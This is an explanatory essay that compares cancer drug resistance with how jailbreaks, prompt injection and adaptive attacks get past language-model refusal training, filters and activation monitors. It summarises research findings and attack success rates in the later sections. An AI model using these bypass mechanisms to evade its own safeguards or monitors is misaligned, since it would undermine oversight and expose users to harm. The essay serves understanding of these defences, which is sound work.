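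BREAKWATER also does not isolate the effect of blocking EGFR. Its most successful group received two drugs that the standard-care group did not, encorafenib and cetuximab, while 81% of the standard-care group received bevacizumab, which the other groups did not. To measure cetuximab's contribution, the trial would have needed a group given only encorafenib and chemotherapy.

Chemotherapy's contribution is easier to see. The ASCO Post's *Updated Results Confirm Benefit of Combination Regimen* reports that the pair alone held the cancer back for 6.8 months, which Elez called "numerically comparable" to standard care. With chemotherapy, the pair held it back for 12.8 months. The investigators stopped enrolling patients for the pair alone partway through, so that group is smaller, and they did not formally test the difference. A later group of BREAKWATER patients took the pair with another chemotherapy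 combination, FOLFIRI. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Pfizer Phase 3 Trials Shows BRAFTOVI Regimen Boosts Progression-Free Survival* reports 15.2 months without progression for these patients, against 8.3 months for those who took FOLFIRI with or without bevacizumab.

Serious adverse events were also more common with the full combination (46.1% of patients) than with standard care (38.9%), although patients stayed on the combination almost twice as long and so had more time to experience one.

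### How the cancer gets past both drugs

Even in BREAKWATER's most successful group, half of the patients had died or seen their cancer progress within about 13 months. Ahronian and Corcoran's group found an early explanation by sequencing tumour samples taken before treatment and after relapse from three patients. Their tumours had shrunk on combinations that included a RAF inhibitor, then regrown. One tumour had gained a 25-fold amplification of the normal gene for KRAS, one of the RAS proteins. Another had gained many copies of the mutant BRAF gene, and the third had a new mutation in MEK1, one of the MEK proteins. In laboratory cells, each of these changes kept the MAPK pathway active despite the drugs, but an ERK inhibitor, which acts at the end of the pathway, could still shut it down.

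The BEACON trial included enough patients to show how common such changes are, which three patients cannot. Tumours shed DNA fragments, called circulating tumour DNA, into the blood, so a blood sample can reveal new mutations without a biopsy. In *Molecular profiling of BRAF-V600E-mutant metastatic colorectal cancer*, Kopetz, Murphy and colleagues (2024) compared blood samples from the start and end of treatment in about 320 patients. The most common new changes were mutations in KRAS, in its relative NRAS and in the gene for MEK1, and extra copies of the gene for the receptor MET. Among patients who had none of these changes at the start, at least one had appeared by the end in 61.8% of those on two drugs, 58.3% of those on three drugs and 6.8% of the control group.

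A mutant RAS protein stays active without a signal from EGFR and can activate CRAF, so the cell no longer needs either protein that the drugs block. Feedback relief opens the same route, but only while a receptor keeps RAS switched on. The mutation makes the change permanent. Extra MET acts one step earlier by giving the cell another receptor that can activate RAS.

These figures may also help to explain why adding the MEK inhibitor binimetinib did so little for survival. New MEK1 mutations appeared in 16.1% of patients on the two-drug combination but in only 3.7% of those who also took binimetinib, which still blocks most of the mutant forms of MEK1. New KRAS mutations, which were more common, appeared about as often with binimetinib (42.5%) as without it (45.0%).

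The contrast with the control group suggests that the drugs favoured cells with these mutations. Control patients spent less time on treatment, because their cancer progressed after a median of 1.5 months instead of about four, but that difference seems too small to explain a ninefold gap. Cetuximab alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the control group took it too.

It is harder to tell whether the mutant cells existed before treatment. Kopetz and Murphy's team found that patients on the BRAF inhibitor combinations gained new mutations 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as the controls. Some of the mutations had a chemical pattern associated with oxidative damage to DNA. The team suggests that cells under these drugs may repair their DNA less accurately, which would give selection more mutations to act on. Selection could explain part of the increase even if repair did not change, because a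 blood test detects a mutation only after the cells carrying it have multiplied. The team could not date the mutations because it had samples only from the start and end of treatment.

Most of the new mutations were present in only a minority of the tumour's cells. Their signal in the blood was usually no more than 30% as strong as that of the most common tumour mutation. More than a third of patients on the combinations had gained at least two changes, so several resistant groups of cells were often growing at once. Together, these groups might explain the relapse, but cells with none of these mutations may also have been growing.

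Better evidence for selection comes from stopping a drug. *A New Era of Salvage-Line Treatment for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Toyokawa, Ooki and colleagues, 2026) discusses patients whose tumours initially had no RAS mutation but became resistant to EGFR antibodies, often by gaining one. Without the antibody, the mutant cells often grow less well than the others and can dwindle until the drug works again. In one study of 39 patients, 53.8% responded when they resumed cetuximab and chemotherapy after a median break of six months from EGFR antibodies. In the CRICKET trial, 21% responded, and none of those who responded had detectable RAS mutations in their blood before they resumed treatment.

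### A drug against RAS itself

Since so much resistance involves RAS, a drug that blocks RAS directly, such as daraxonrasib, might prevent more of it. Daraxonrasib binds to cyclophilin A, a common protein in the cell, and together they attach to active RAS and stop it from passing on its signal. The drug acts on normal and mutant KRAS, NRAS and HRAS.

More than 90% of pancreatic cancers have a KRAS mutation. Wu, Herzberg and Manji (2026), in *Current landscape of RAS-targeted therapy for pancreatic cancer*, describe a trial of 500 previously treated patients in which median survival was 13.2 months with daraxonrasib and 6.7 months with chemotherapy. Gains of that size are rare in this disease, and the drug now has US approval. But the median time without progression on daraxonrasib was only 7.2 months, and Wu and colleagues call resistance "near universal" when patients take a drug of this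 kind alone.

Aronchik, Kar and colleagues looked for the reasons in *Acquired resistance to the RAS(ON) multi-selective inhibitor daraxonrasib*, published in August 2026. They sequenced more than 800 genes in blood samples from 44 patients with pancreatic cancer, comparing samples taken before treatment with those taken after the cancer had progressed. Many of the researchers work for the drug's maker, Revolution Medicines. All 44 patients had gone more than three months without progression, so the study covers tumours that became resistant and excludes those that never responded.

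The second sample contained new alterations in the RAS signalling pathway in 26 of the 44 patients (59%). The most common was KRAS amplification, which 16 patients had gained. Eleven had changes in MAPK pathway genes, four in PI3K pathway genes and four in receptor genes, including HER2, MET and FGFR1. These groups overlap because 11 patients had gained more than one change.

In all 16 patients with amplification, the extra copies appeared to be of the mutant KRAS gene that had driven the cancer from the start. More copies mean more KRAS protein for the drug to block. The researchers tested whether this could cause resistance by engineering pancreatic cancer cells to produce increasing amounts of mutant KRAS. ERK activity rose with the amount of KRAS, and the drug became less effective.

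None of the 44 patients had gained a second mutation in KRAS itself, a known cause of resistance to earlier drugs that target one mutant form of KRAS. Such mutations remain possible with daraxonrasib, because a laboratory screen found several that protect cells from it, and another group found new KRAS mutations in 2 of 40 patients with other kinds of cancer. Zero cases in 44 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

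### Eighteen patients without a genetic explanation

In the remaining 18 patients, Aronchik and colleagues found no genetic change likely to have caused the resistance. They suggest that about 40% of relapsing tumours "potentially" become resistant by nongenetic means. These 18 may not be cases of adaptive resistance, though, because a blood test that finds no mutation is weak evidence that there is none.

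Some tumours shed very little DNA, so the test can miss alterations. Only five of the 18 patients had no new alterations. In the other 13, the test found new alterations, but these were either in genes that often mutate in ageing blood cells or in tumour-suppressor genes where the change may have been present all along, in too little DNA for the first test to detect. The test also covered only a small fraction of human genes. The researchers note that the test cannot rule out a mutation in the gene for cyclophilin A, which the drug needs to work.

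A tumour might also regrow because too little of the drug reaches it. Thirteen other patients in the same trial took lower doses, and 31% of them gained RAS-pathway alterations, compared with 59% at the higher doses. This difference could be due to chance (P = 0.11). If it is real, one explanation is that a weaker block lets cells grow without a mutation, in which case they may not have needed to adapt either.

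To demonstrate adaptive resistance in a patient, a biopsy at relapse would have to show that the growth signal had returned and that no mutation accounted for it. Ideally, a second drug against the suspected receptor would then lower the signal again. The 26 patients with genetic changes could also have had adaptive resistance, because both kinds of resistance can develop in the same tumour.

The positive evidence so far comes from laboratory models. Daraxonrasib increased HER2 on the surface of pancreatic cancer cells, especially at higher doses, though the size of the effect varied between cell lines. Another line, KP-4, has a known autocrine loop between MET and its ligand, HGF. KP-4 tumours in mice shrank on daraxonrasib but were growing again after 14 days. Adding amivantamab, an antibody that blocks both EGFR and MET, made the tumours shrink further and for longer. This is consistent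 with a bypass through MET, but it does not show that MET was solely responsible, because amivantamab also blocks EGFR and the cells have extra copies of MYC, another gene that promotes growth.

### Why two drugs can beat one

For mutations, simple arithmetic favours combinations. Suppose a tumour contains a billion cells and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of carrying a mutation that defeats a particular drug. About 100 cells will then resist that drug:

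10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100.

If a second drug requires a different mutation with the same odds, and the two are independent, the expected number of cells that resist both is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 0.00001.

Only about one tumour in 100,000 would contain such a cell. But if one mutation defeats both drugs, and it too has a one-in-ten-million chance, the number is back to 100. (Layered filters on a language model raise a similar question, namely whether one input can get past all of them.)

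Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, work this out more realistically by letting cells divide, die and mutate as the tumour grows. In their model, the average share of cells that carry one particular mutation when the tumour reaches M cells is

μ = (u / s) × ln(Ms).

Here u is the chance of that mutation at each division, about one in a billion, and s is the chance that a single cell's descendants do not die out. If n mutations can each cause resistance to a drug, about M × n × μ cells resist it. For two drugs with no resistance mutation in common, about M × n₁ × n₂ × μ² cells resist both. If even one mutation can cause resistance to both, it alone contributes about M × μ cells, which is usually far more.

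The team estimated growth rates from melanoma patients on vemurafenib and assumed that 50 mutations could defeat each drug. With these values, a tumour of a billion cells contains on average about 12,700 cells that resist one drug. If the two drugs share no resistance mutation, an average of 0.16 cells resist both. Most of these tumours have no doubly resistant cell, while a few have many because one arose early and multiplied. A single shared mutation raises the average to about 250.

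Bozic and colleagues then applied the model to 22 patients with between 900 million and 300 billion tumour cells each. A single drug failed in all of them. Two drugs with no shared resistance mutation had a 0.1% to 28% risk of failure, depending mainly on how much tumour the patient had. If the drugs shared one such mutation, the risk was 68% for the patient with the fewest tumour cells and almost 100% for most of the others.

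If a patient takes the first drug alone, the cells that resist it can grow back to a billion. By the simplified sum, about 100 of these will also resist the second drug, so the advantage of having two drugs is lost. In the model, two drugs with no shared resistance mutation cleared a billion-cell tumour more than 99% of the time when given together, and never when given one after the other.

BREAKWATER loosely supports giving drugs together. The standard-care group lived half as long as patients who took the full combination from the start, even though 72% of the standard-care patients who went on to another drug treatment received one based on a BRAF inhibitor. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because 88 of the 227 patients who had stopped standard care had received no further drug treatment by the time of the analysis.

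No trial of encorafenib and cetuximab has come near a 99% success rate, and the BEACON blood samples suggest why. In the model, each drug would shrink the tumour by itself if the cells were sensitive to it. Cetuximab barely does this in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer, even with chemotherapy. It mainly stops EGFR from undoing encorafenib's effect, so the two drugs act more like a single block on the MAPK pathway, and one RAS mutation can make the cells resistant to both.

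Chemotherapy is a better candidate for an independent second treatment, since it attacks dividing cells without relying on a block in the MAPK pathway. In *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer*, Kopetz, Yoshino and colleagues (2025) suggest that chemotherapy and the targeted drugs may kill different groups of cells within a tumour, though they say the mechanism is unknown.

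### When almost every cell can switch on the bypass

This arithmetic works because resistance mutations are rare and arise separately in different cells. A loop that the drug itself induces can appear in many cells at once. Suppose half the cells in a billion-cell tumour can survive the first drug by switching on another receptor. Then 500 million cells survive, compared with 100 in the earlier example. If the same receptor also protects them from the second drug, adding that drug leaves all 500 million alive.

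Multiplying the odds for each drug would be wrong here because the outcomes have a common cause. The cells have much the same signalling connections and meet the same drug, and a ligand from neighbouring tissue can reach many of them at once. Bozic and colleagues acknowledge that growth factors such as HGF can protect cells from several kinase inhibitors that act on different pathways. Treating the tumour earlier also helps less against a bypass loop than against mutations. A tumour one-tenth the size has fewer than one-tenth as many doubly resistant mutants, but the share of its cells that can switch on the loop may be the same.

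Half is an arbitrary figure, and most cells that survive a drug may never divide again, as the filmed lung cancer cells showed. Those that do divide matter for another reason, which is that they give mutations more time to arise. In the model by Bozic and colleagues, the chance that at least one lasting, doubly resistant line of cells arises during treatment is

1 − exp(M × u × n₁₂ × s / s′),

where n₁₂ is the number of mutations that defeat both drugs and s′ is a negative number that moves further from zero as the drugs kill cells faster. For a billion cells and one shared mutation, the chance is 28% if the tumour shrinks by 3% a day and 63% if it shrinks by 1% a day. An induced loop that only slows the tumour's decline could therefore make genetic resistance more likely.

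Doctors can predict an induced loop more easily than scattered mutations if most of the cells respond to a drug in the same way. They can then treat it from the start, as they now do by giving cetuximab with encorafenib. The response can even provide a target. Aronchik and colleagues gave mice daraxonrasib together with trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that binds to HER2 and carries a toxic drug into the cell. In one model, the tumours disappeared and did not return after treatment stopped. In another, whose cells had very little HER2 and gained hardly any more under daraxonrasib, adding the antibody made no meaningful difference.

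## Why does a narrow fix to a language model leave other routes open?

A patch usually leaves the model's underlying abilities in place, so inputs it fails to cover can still elicit them. Refusal training and filters miss inputs for different reasons.

### Two gaps in refusal training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. A jailbreak can create a situation in which refusing would go against the first two aims. The conflict comes from what the training rewards, so more data or a larger model does not remove it. In the method that Wei and colleagues give as the basis for GPT-4, the training score penalises the model for drifting from its pre-trained version, even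 while it is learning to refuse.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model may interpret and answer a request in a form that its refusal training never included. Williams-King and colleagues attribute this to developers adding safety late, when the model can already act on more inputs than fine-tuning can cover. Making the model more capable can widen the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret some of the altered requests that Wei and colleagues tried, while GPT-4 could interpret them and complied with some.

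Their tests also included what looks like an early patch, as Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The role-play attack that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded on 75% of 32 harmful requests with that model, but it failed every time on Claude. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks got past Claude. Claude also refused a harmless request written as role play, which suggests that the training had made it react to the form of a request more than to its meaning.

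Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of either model, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. Later work still uses their explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and refines it, while noting that researchers still don't fully understand why particular jailbreaks work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually, and reports that the results support it. Combinations were also the strongest attacks in 2023, as one would expect if refusal training covers single techniques better than combinations.

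### What one patch covers

Suppose a model can understand a forbidden request in 100 different forms, and its refusal training covers the first 60. A user discovers that form 61 works. The developer trains the model to refuse many examples of form 61, and the effect carries over to four similar forms, 62 to 65. The model still answers form 80, which has the same meaning but resembles none of the new training examples. The patch has fixed the form the user found, but 35 of the 40 open routes remain.

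Attackers also combine jailbreak techniques, which makes the number of possible attacks much larger. The *AI Security Leaderboard* began with 67 techniques and counted more than 100 million valid ways to combine them. Its testers adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact published wording. They found that the underlying mechanism still works with new wording.

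A developer does not have to close the forms one by one if the training generalises well. Write R(m, f) for the chance that the model refuses a request with meaning m in form f. Ideally the form would make no difference:

R(m, f) = R(m, f′) for any two forms f and f′.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a "failure of invariance". Its method trains a model to refuse a disguised request as it would the plain one. The training used 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions, and the test used 100 different requests in the same format. That is a good test of whether the training carries over to new requests, but a weaker test of whether it carries over to new kinds of disguise, which matters more for knowing what routes a patch leaves open.

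How well such training prevents jailbreaks also depends on what the model is trained to keep the same. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training a model to produce the same words for both versions of a request with training it to have the same internal activity. Both methods reduced jailbreaks, but matching the words reduced them much more. The researchers suspect that matching internal activity produced a detector that rarely flags harmless requests but misses many harmful ones.

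Even a patch that reaches every form may only make the forbidden behaviour rare. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves a theorem about this case. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, where the bad component has a share α. A suitable prompt shifts the balance, because each added piece of text fits the bad component better than the good one. A prompt can bring out the bad behaviour once its length reaches

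(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4),

where β measures how easily text separates the two components and ε is the permitted shortfall from the bad component's behaviour. Because α appears inside a logarithm, training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only ln(1000)/β, or about 6.9/β, to the length. The theorem needs the model to divide into two distinguishable components in this way, and it needs α to be above zero. It shows that a working prompt exists. Finding the prompt, and getting it past a filter, may still be hard.

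### How refusal works inside the model

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models with and without safety training at each position in a harmful answer. They measured the difference between the two sets of predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

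D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token w, q(w) is the probability that the original model gives it, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero when the two models agree. In both the Llama and the Gemma models that the group tested, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Safety training had mostly changed how the answers began.

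The opening words of a model's answer strongly affect whether the answer is harmful. Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the test requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with a stock refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. But the protection largely ends after the opening. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chance that a safety-trained model would continue it rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%.

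Qi and colleagues explain why training would teach a model to refuse at the start of an answer but not partway through a harmful one. People who write example answers do not naturally start to comply and then refuse halfway. In the later stage of training, which scores the model's own answers, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. When the group added examples of answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, the models resisted several common attacks better.

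Refusal can also depend on a small part of a model's internal activity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. A "direction" is a particular pattern in the long list of numbers that a model computes at each step. In every model, removing one direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Ordinary users of a closed model can't make these changes, because they require access to the model's internals. But an automated attack that works through text alone also weakened the same pattern.

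*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this account. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues examined 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities, and found that each had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% in the non-safety categories. The 2024 finding therefore largely holds for the refusals that jailbreaks target.

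However, there may be more than one way to weaken refusals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) identifies a compliant-persona direction that also suppresses refusal. Its similarity to the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, on a scale where −1 would mean the refusal direction reversed. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

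*Minionese* also describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's internal activity still marks the request as harmful. Consistent with this, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of harm in a model's internal state became clearer as a harmful answer went on. The information needed for a later refusal is therefore often present, but shallow training fails to connect it to the refusal once the answer has begun.

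*ShallowDefend* (2026) still applies the diagnosis of shallow refusal to today's models, though it relies on the 2024 work for support. Its remedy is to train the model to assess a request before answering. This spreads the effect of the training across the whole assessment, so the protection does not depend on a single opening phrase.

### What a smaller filter can miss

Adding or updating a filter is cheaper and quicker than retraining the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains that this advantage also creates a weakness. A filter that checks every prompt has to be smaller and faster than the model it guards, so it may miss inputs that the model can interpret. The filter lets such a request through, and the model answers it. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used this gap to get forbidden information past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek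 and Grok.

Wei and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2023 and called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model. Without it, each improvement to the model can enable it to handle new kinds of input that an unchanged filter does not cover. Updating the filter for one kind does not close the gap in ability between the filter and the model, so other kinds may still get through.

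Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no update can close the gap. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts. For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a source of harmful prompts and a language model that gives harmful answers to them, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The filter's makers may query the model while building the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's weights or internal activity. The filter must also let most innocent prompts through, because blocking every prompt would be safe but would make the model useless.

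The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make and lock a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The best-known design uses repeated squaring. In a small example, the starting number is 2, and each round squares the current number and keeps only the remainder after division by 77. After ten rounds the result is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the work. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and a standard theorem lets them replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. When the prime factors are hundreds of digits long, there is no known shortcut for anyone who doesn't know them, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

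In the proof, the harmful request is hidden in such a puzzle, and the prompt containing it looks like any other from the innocent source. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, but the model does.

The theorem proves only that some models exist which a fast external filter cannot protect, although Quanta Magazine presents it as a result about every system that relies on filters. Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to open puzzles and obey what it finds inside. They concede that this behaviour may be "contrived", but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and they cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. Their argument is a reason for developers to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that any deployed model has this flaw. The theorem also doesn't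 estimate how often real attacks would get through a real filter.

Two kinds of filter fall outside it altogether. One is a filter with about as much computing power as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask why a developer who could trust such a filter would not use it in place of the model. The other is a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes monitors of this kind for Google's models, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends them alongside independent filters on inputs and outputs. If a jailbroken model still registers harm internally, as Zhao and colleagues found, such a monitor does not have to decode the prompt for itself. It can use the work that the model has already done. (It can have blind spots of its own, of course.)

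Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check outputs, which holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. But the theorem concerns outputs whose harm is very hard to detect. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on filters that look for plainly dangerous instructions in readable text.

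### Does a patch ever make another attack easier?

In the example with 100 forms, form 80 works as well after the patch as it did before, so the patch left this route open but did not create it. Feedback relief in a tumour is different, because the drug strengthens the second signal by removing the feedback that suppressed it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the same distinction for safety training in general, noting that failing to prevent misuse does not by itself contribute to it.

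We can measure the difference by comparing another attack's success rate before and after a patch. If the patch missed a route that was already there, the rate should stay about the same. If the patch induced or strengthened the route, the rate should rise.

Most evidence suggests that the other routes existed before the fix. For one group of defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeed with and without the defence. Still, a patch that retrains a model changes weights that serve many purposes, so effects on its other behaviour are quite possible. Safety training is easily disturbed. Qi and colleagues raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with six small updates on harmful examples, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

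*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects systematically in 32 open models that had received a defence against harmful output, bias or leaks of private data, measuring whether the other risks had changed. Risk rose significantly in 83 of 166 comparisons and fell in 45. After one safety fix to a Mistral model, the success of an attack that extracts email addresses from the training data rose by 60%. Asking the model directly for private information showed no change, so a simple test would have missed the problem.

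This is evidence that a safety fix can make another attack easier, though with some reservations. The 60% is a relative increase, which can make a small change look large. When Meng and colleagues applied the defences themselves, fixes aimed at harmful output lowered other risks 17 times and raised them 9 times. The group also trained models on mathematics problems to check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, but only for four cases, which did not include the Mistral model. In those four, the defence raised the risk more than the mathematics training did. In one, a privacy fix made a small Llama model 35% more likely to comply with harmful instructions, while the mathematics training made it 6% less likely.

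Even the clearest of these cases resembles a drug's side effect more than a bypass. The Mistral fix targeted harmful output, but private data became easier to steal. In BRAF-mutant colon cancer, by contrast, EGFR restores the same signal that the drug had blocked. The equivalent in a language model would be a patch against one jailbreak that made another jailbreak more successful at producing the same forbidden output.

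Comparing successive versions of a model can suggest that a narrow fix left other routes open, but it can't establish this. The *AI Security Leaderboard* counted "universal" jailbreaks, meaning those that work on more than 75% of requests in a field. Testers with expert guidance found ten for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. But Grok 4.5 was a new model and not just a patch, so other changes could have caused the increases.

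*The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) argues more broadly that the better developers align a model with human values, the easier it may become to turn the model against those values. The single refusal direction gives this some support, since a person with access to the weights can remove a behaviour more easily if it depends on one feature. But removing refusal mostly restores the willingness to answer that the model had before refusal training.

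Some attacks do depend on the defence, because they exploit its mistakes. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that an attacker can trigger a safeguard's false alarms to block a legitimate user's requests. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) reported that at least one malware developer had put text about nuclear and biological weapons into spyware, apparently so that an AI system's refusal training would stop it from analysing the spyware.

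Researchers at Socket, the security company that analysed the spyware, thought the trick practical only against poorly designed systems that rely on a language model for the first check. They stressed that conventional detection methods still work, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. In such a case, the attacker makes the model refuse when it shouldn't, but obtains no forbidden output. Prompt-injection defences can cause a similar error without an attacker. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested four of them and found that each made models obey planted instructions less often but also ignore more of the material they were supposed to process.

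## How do defences fare against an attacker who adapts to them?

Developers usually test a defence on static attacks, which already exist and were written without knowledge of that defence. An adaptive attacker revises each failed attempt and tries again, and so may get past a defence that stops every static attack.

A static test is like testing a drug only on cells that have never been exposed to it. In Cabanos and Hata's lung cancer experiment, the drug would have seemed successful if testing had stopped once most of the cells had died, before resistance emerged. The early result measured how sensitive the cells were, not how long the response would last. The comparison is imperfect because the tumour cells themselves changed under the drug, while in an adaptive test of a language model usually only the attacker's input changes.

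### Twelve published defences

Much of the later work starts from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions released in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using four methods. The first used gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input would affect the model's output. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for successful attempts. The third was an automated search in which a language model kept revising the most promising attempts. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

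The team chose the attacks it expected to work best against each defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, while the defences' original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

Some of the defences add instructions or markings to the text that a model reads. Spotlighting, for example, marks which text the model should trust. Static attacks had succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. One of these is MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time.

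The team also tested four filters. PIGuard resisted best, but 71% of attacks still succeeded against it, and the other three let through more than 90%. The remaining defences depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know. MELON, for example, runs an AI agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it still takes the same actions, which would suggest that planted text is directing it. Keeping MELON secret helped a little. On one model, the search succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked and 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it.

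Many of these tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, travel bookings and other tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The table shows some results of the search. The number of tries is a median over only the cases where the search succeeded.

| Model and defence | Success of static attack | Success of adaptive search | Tries before first success | User tasks completed |
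|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

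PIGuard and MELON stopped the static attack completely, but both failed in most cases once the attacker could adapt. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, so some of its resistance came from blocking text the agent needed.

The search's success also depended on the model. With no added defence, it succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini and 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini lowered the rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have broken this model more often, but did not test that.

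As a group, people did better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both had attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario. This compares one run of the search with the combined results of many people. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

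Defences that read a model's internal activity can fail in the same way. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how Schwinn and Geisler broke Circuit Breakers, a training method that targets this activity, in 100% of cases. They made only three changes to an attack that the method's developers had already tested it against. Bailey and colleagues got past monitors of internal activity by searching for attacks that produced harmful output while making the activity look harmless. Both attacks need access to the model's internals, so they are a greater threat to models whose weights anyone can download.

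### Broken, or slower to break?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, in attacks on filters, let the search use the filter's confidence score. Real attackers often have less. The conclusion that these defences have gaps still holds, since one working attack is enough to prove a gap. But the tests don't show how much protection a defence gives against someone with fewer tries and less information.

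Judging by the table, some defences slowed the attacker down. The median number of tries rose from 13 to 46 with PIGuard, and was 37 for MetaSecAlign compared with 14 for the original Llama model. For an automated attacker, 46 tries is very few, but the extra tries might matter more to a person whose account the developer closes after several suspicious requests.

In one scenario of the competition, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of people's submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON still failed by the study's main standard, but people needed more than 20 times as many attempts for each success. These rates are rough because participants varied in skill and chose where to spend their effort. In some other scenarios, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without one.

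Cancer researchers would value a treatment that delays the cancer, even if it eventually fails. The most successful combination in BREAKWATER only delayed the cancer in many patients, but it doubled median survival compared with standard care. Delaying a jailbreak in a language model is less useful, because other people can reuse a jailbreak once it is published, whereas resistance in one patient's tumour does not spread to other patients.

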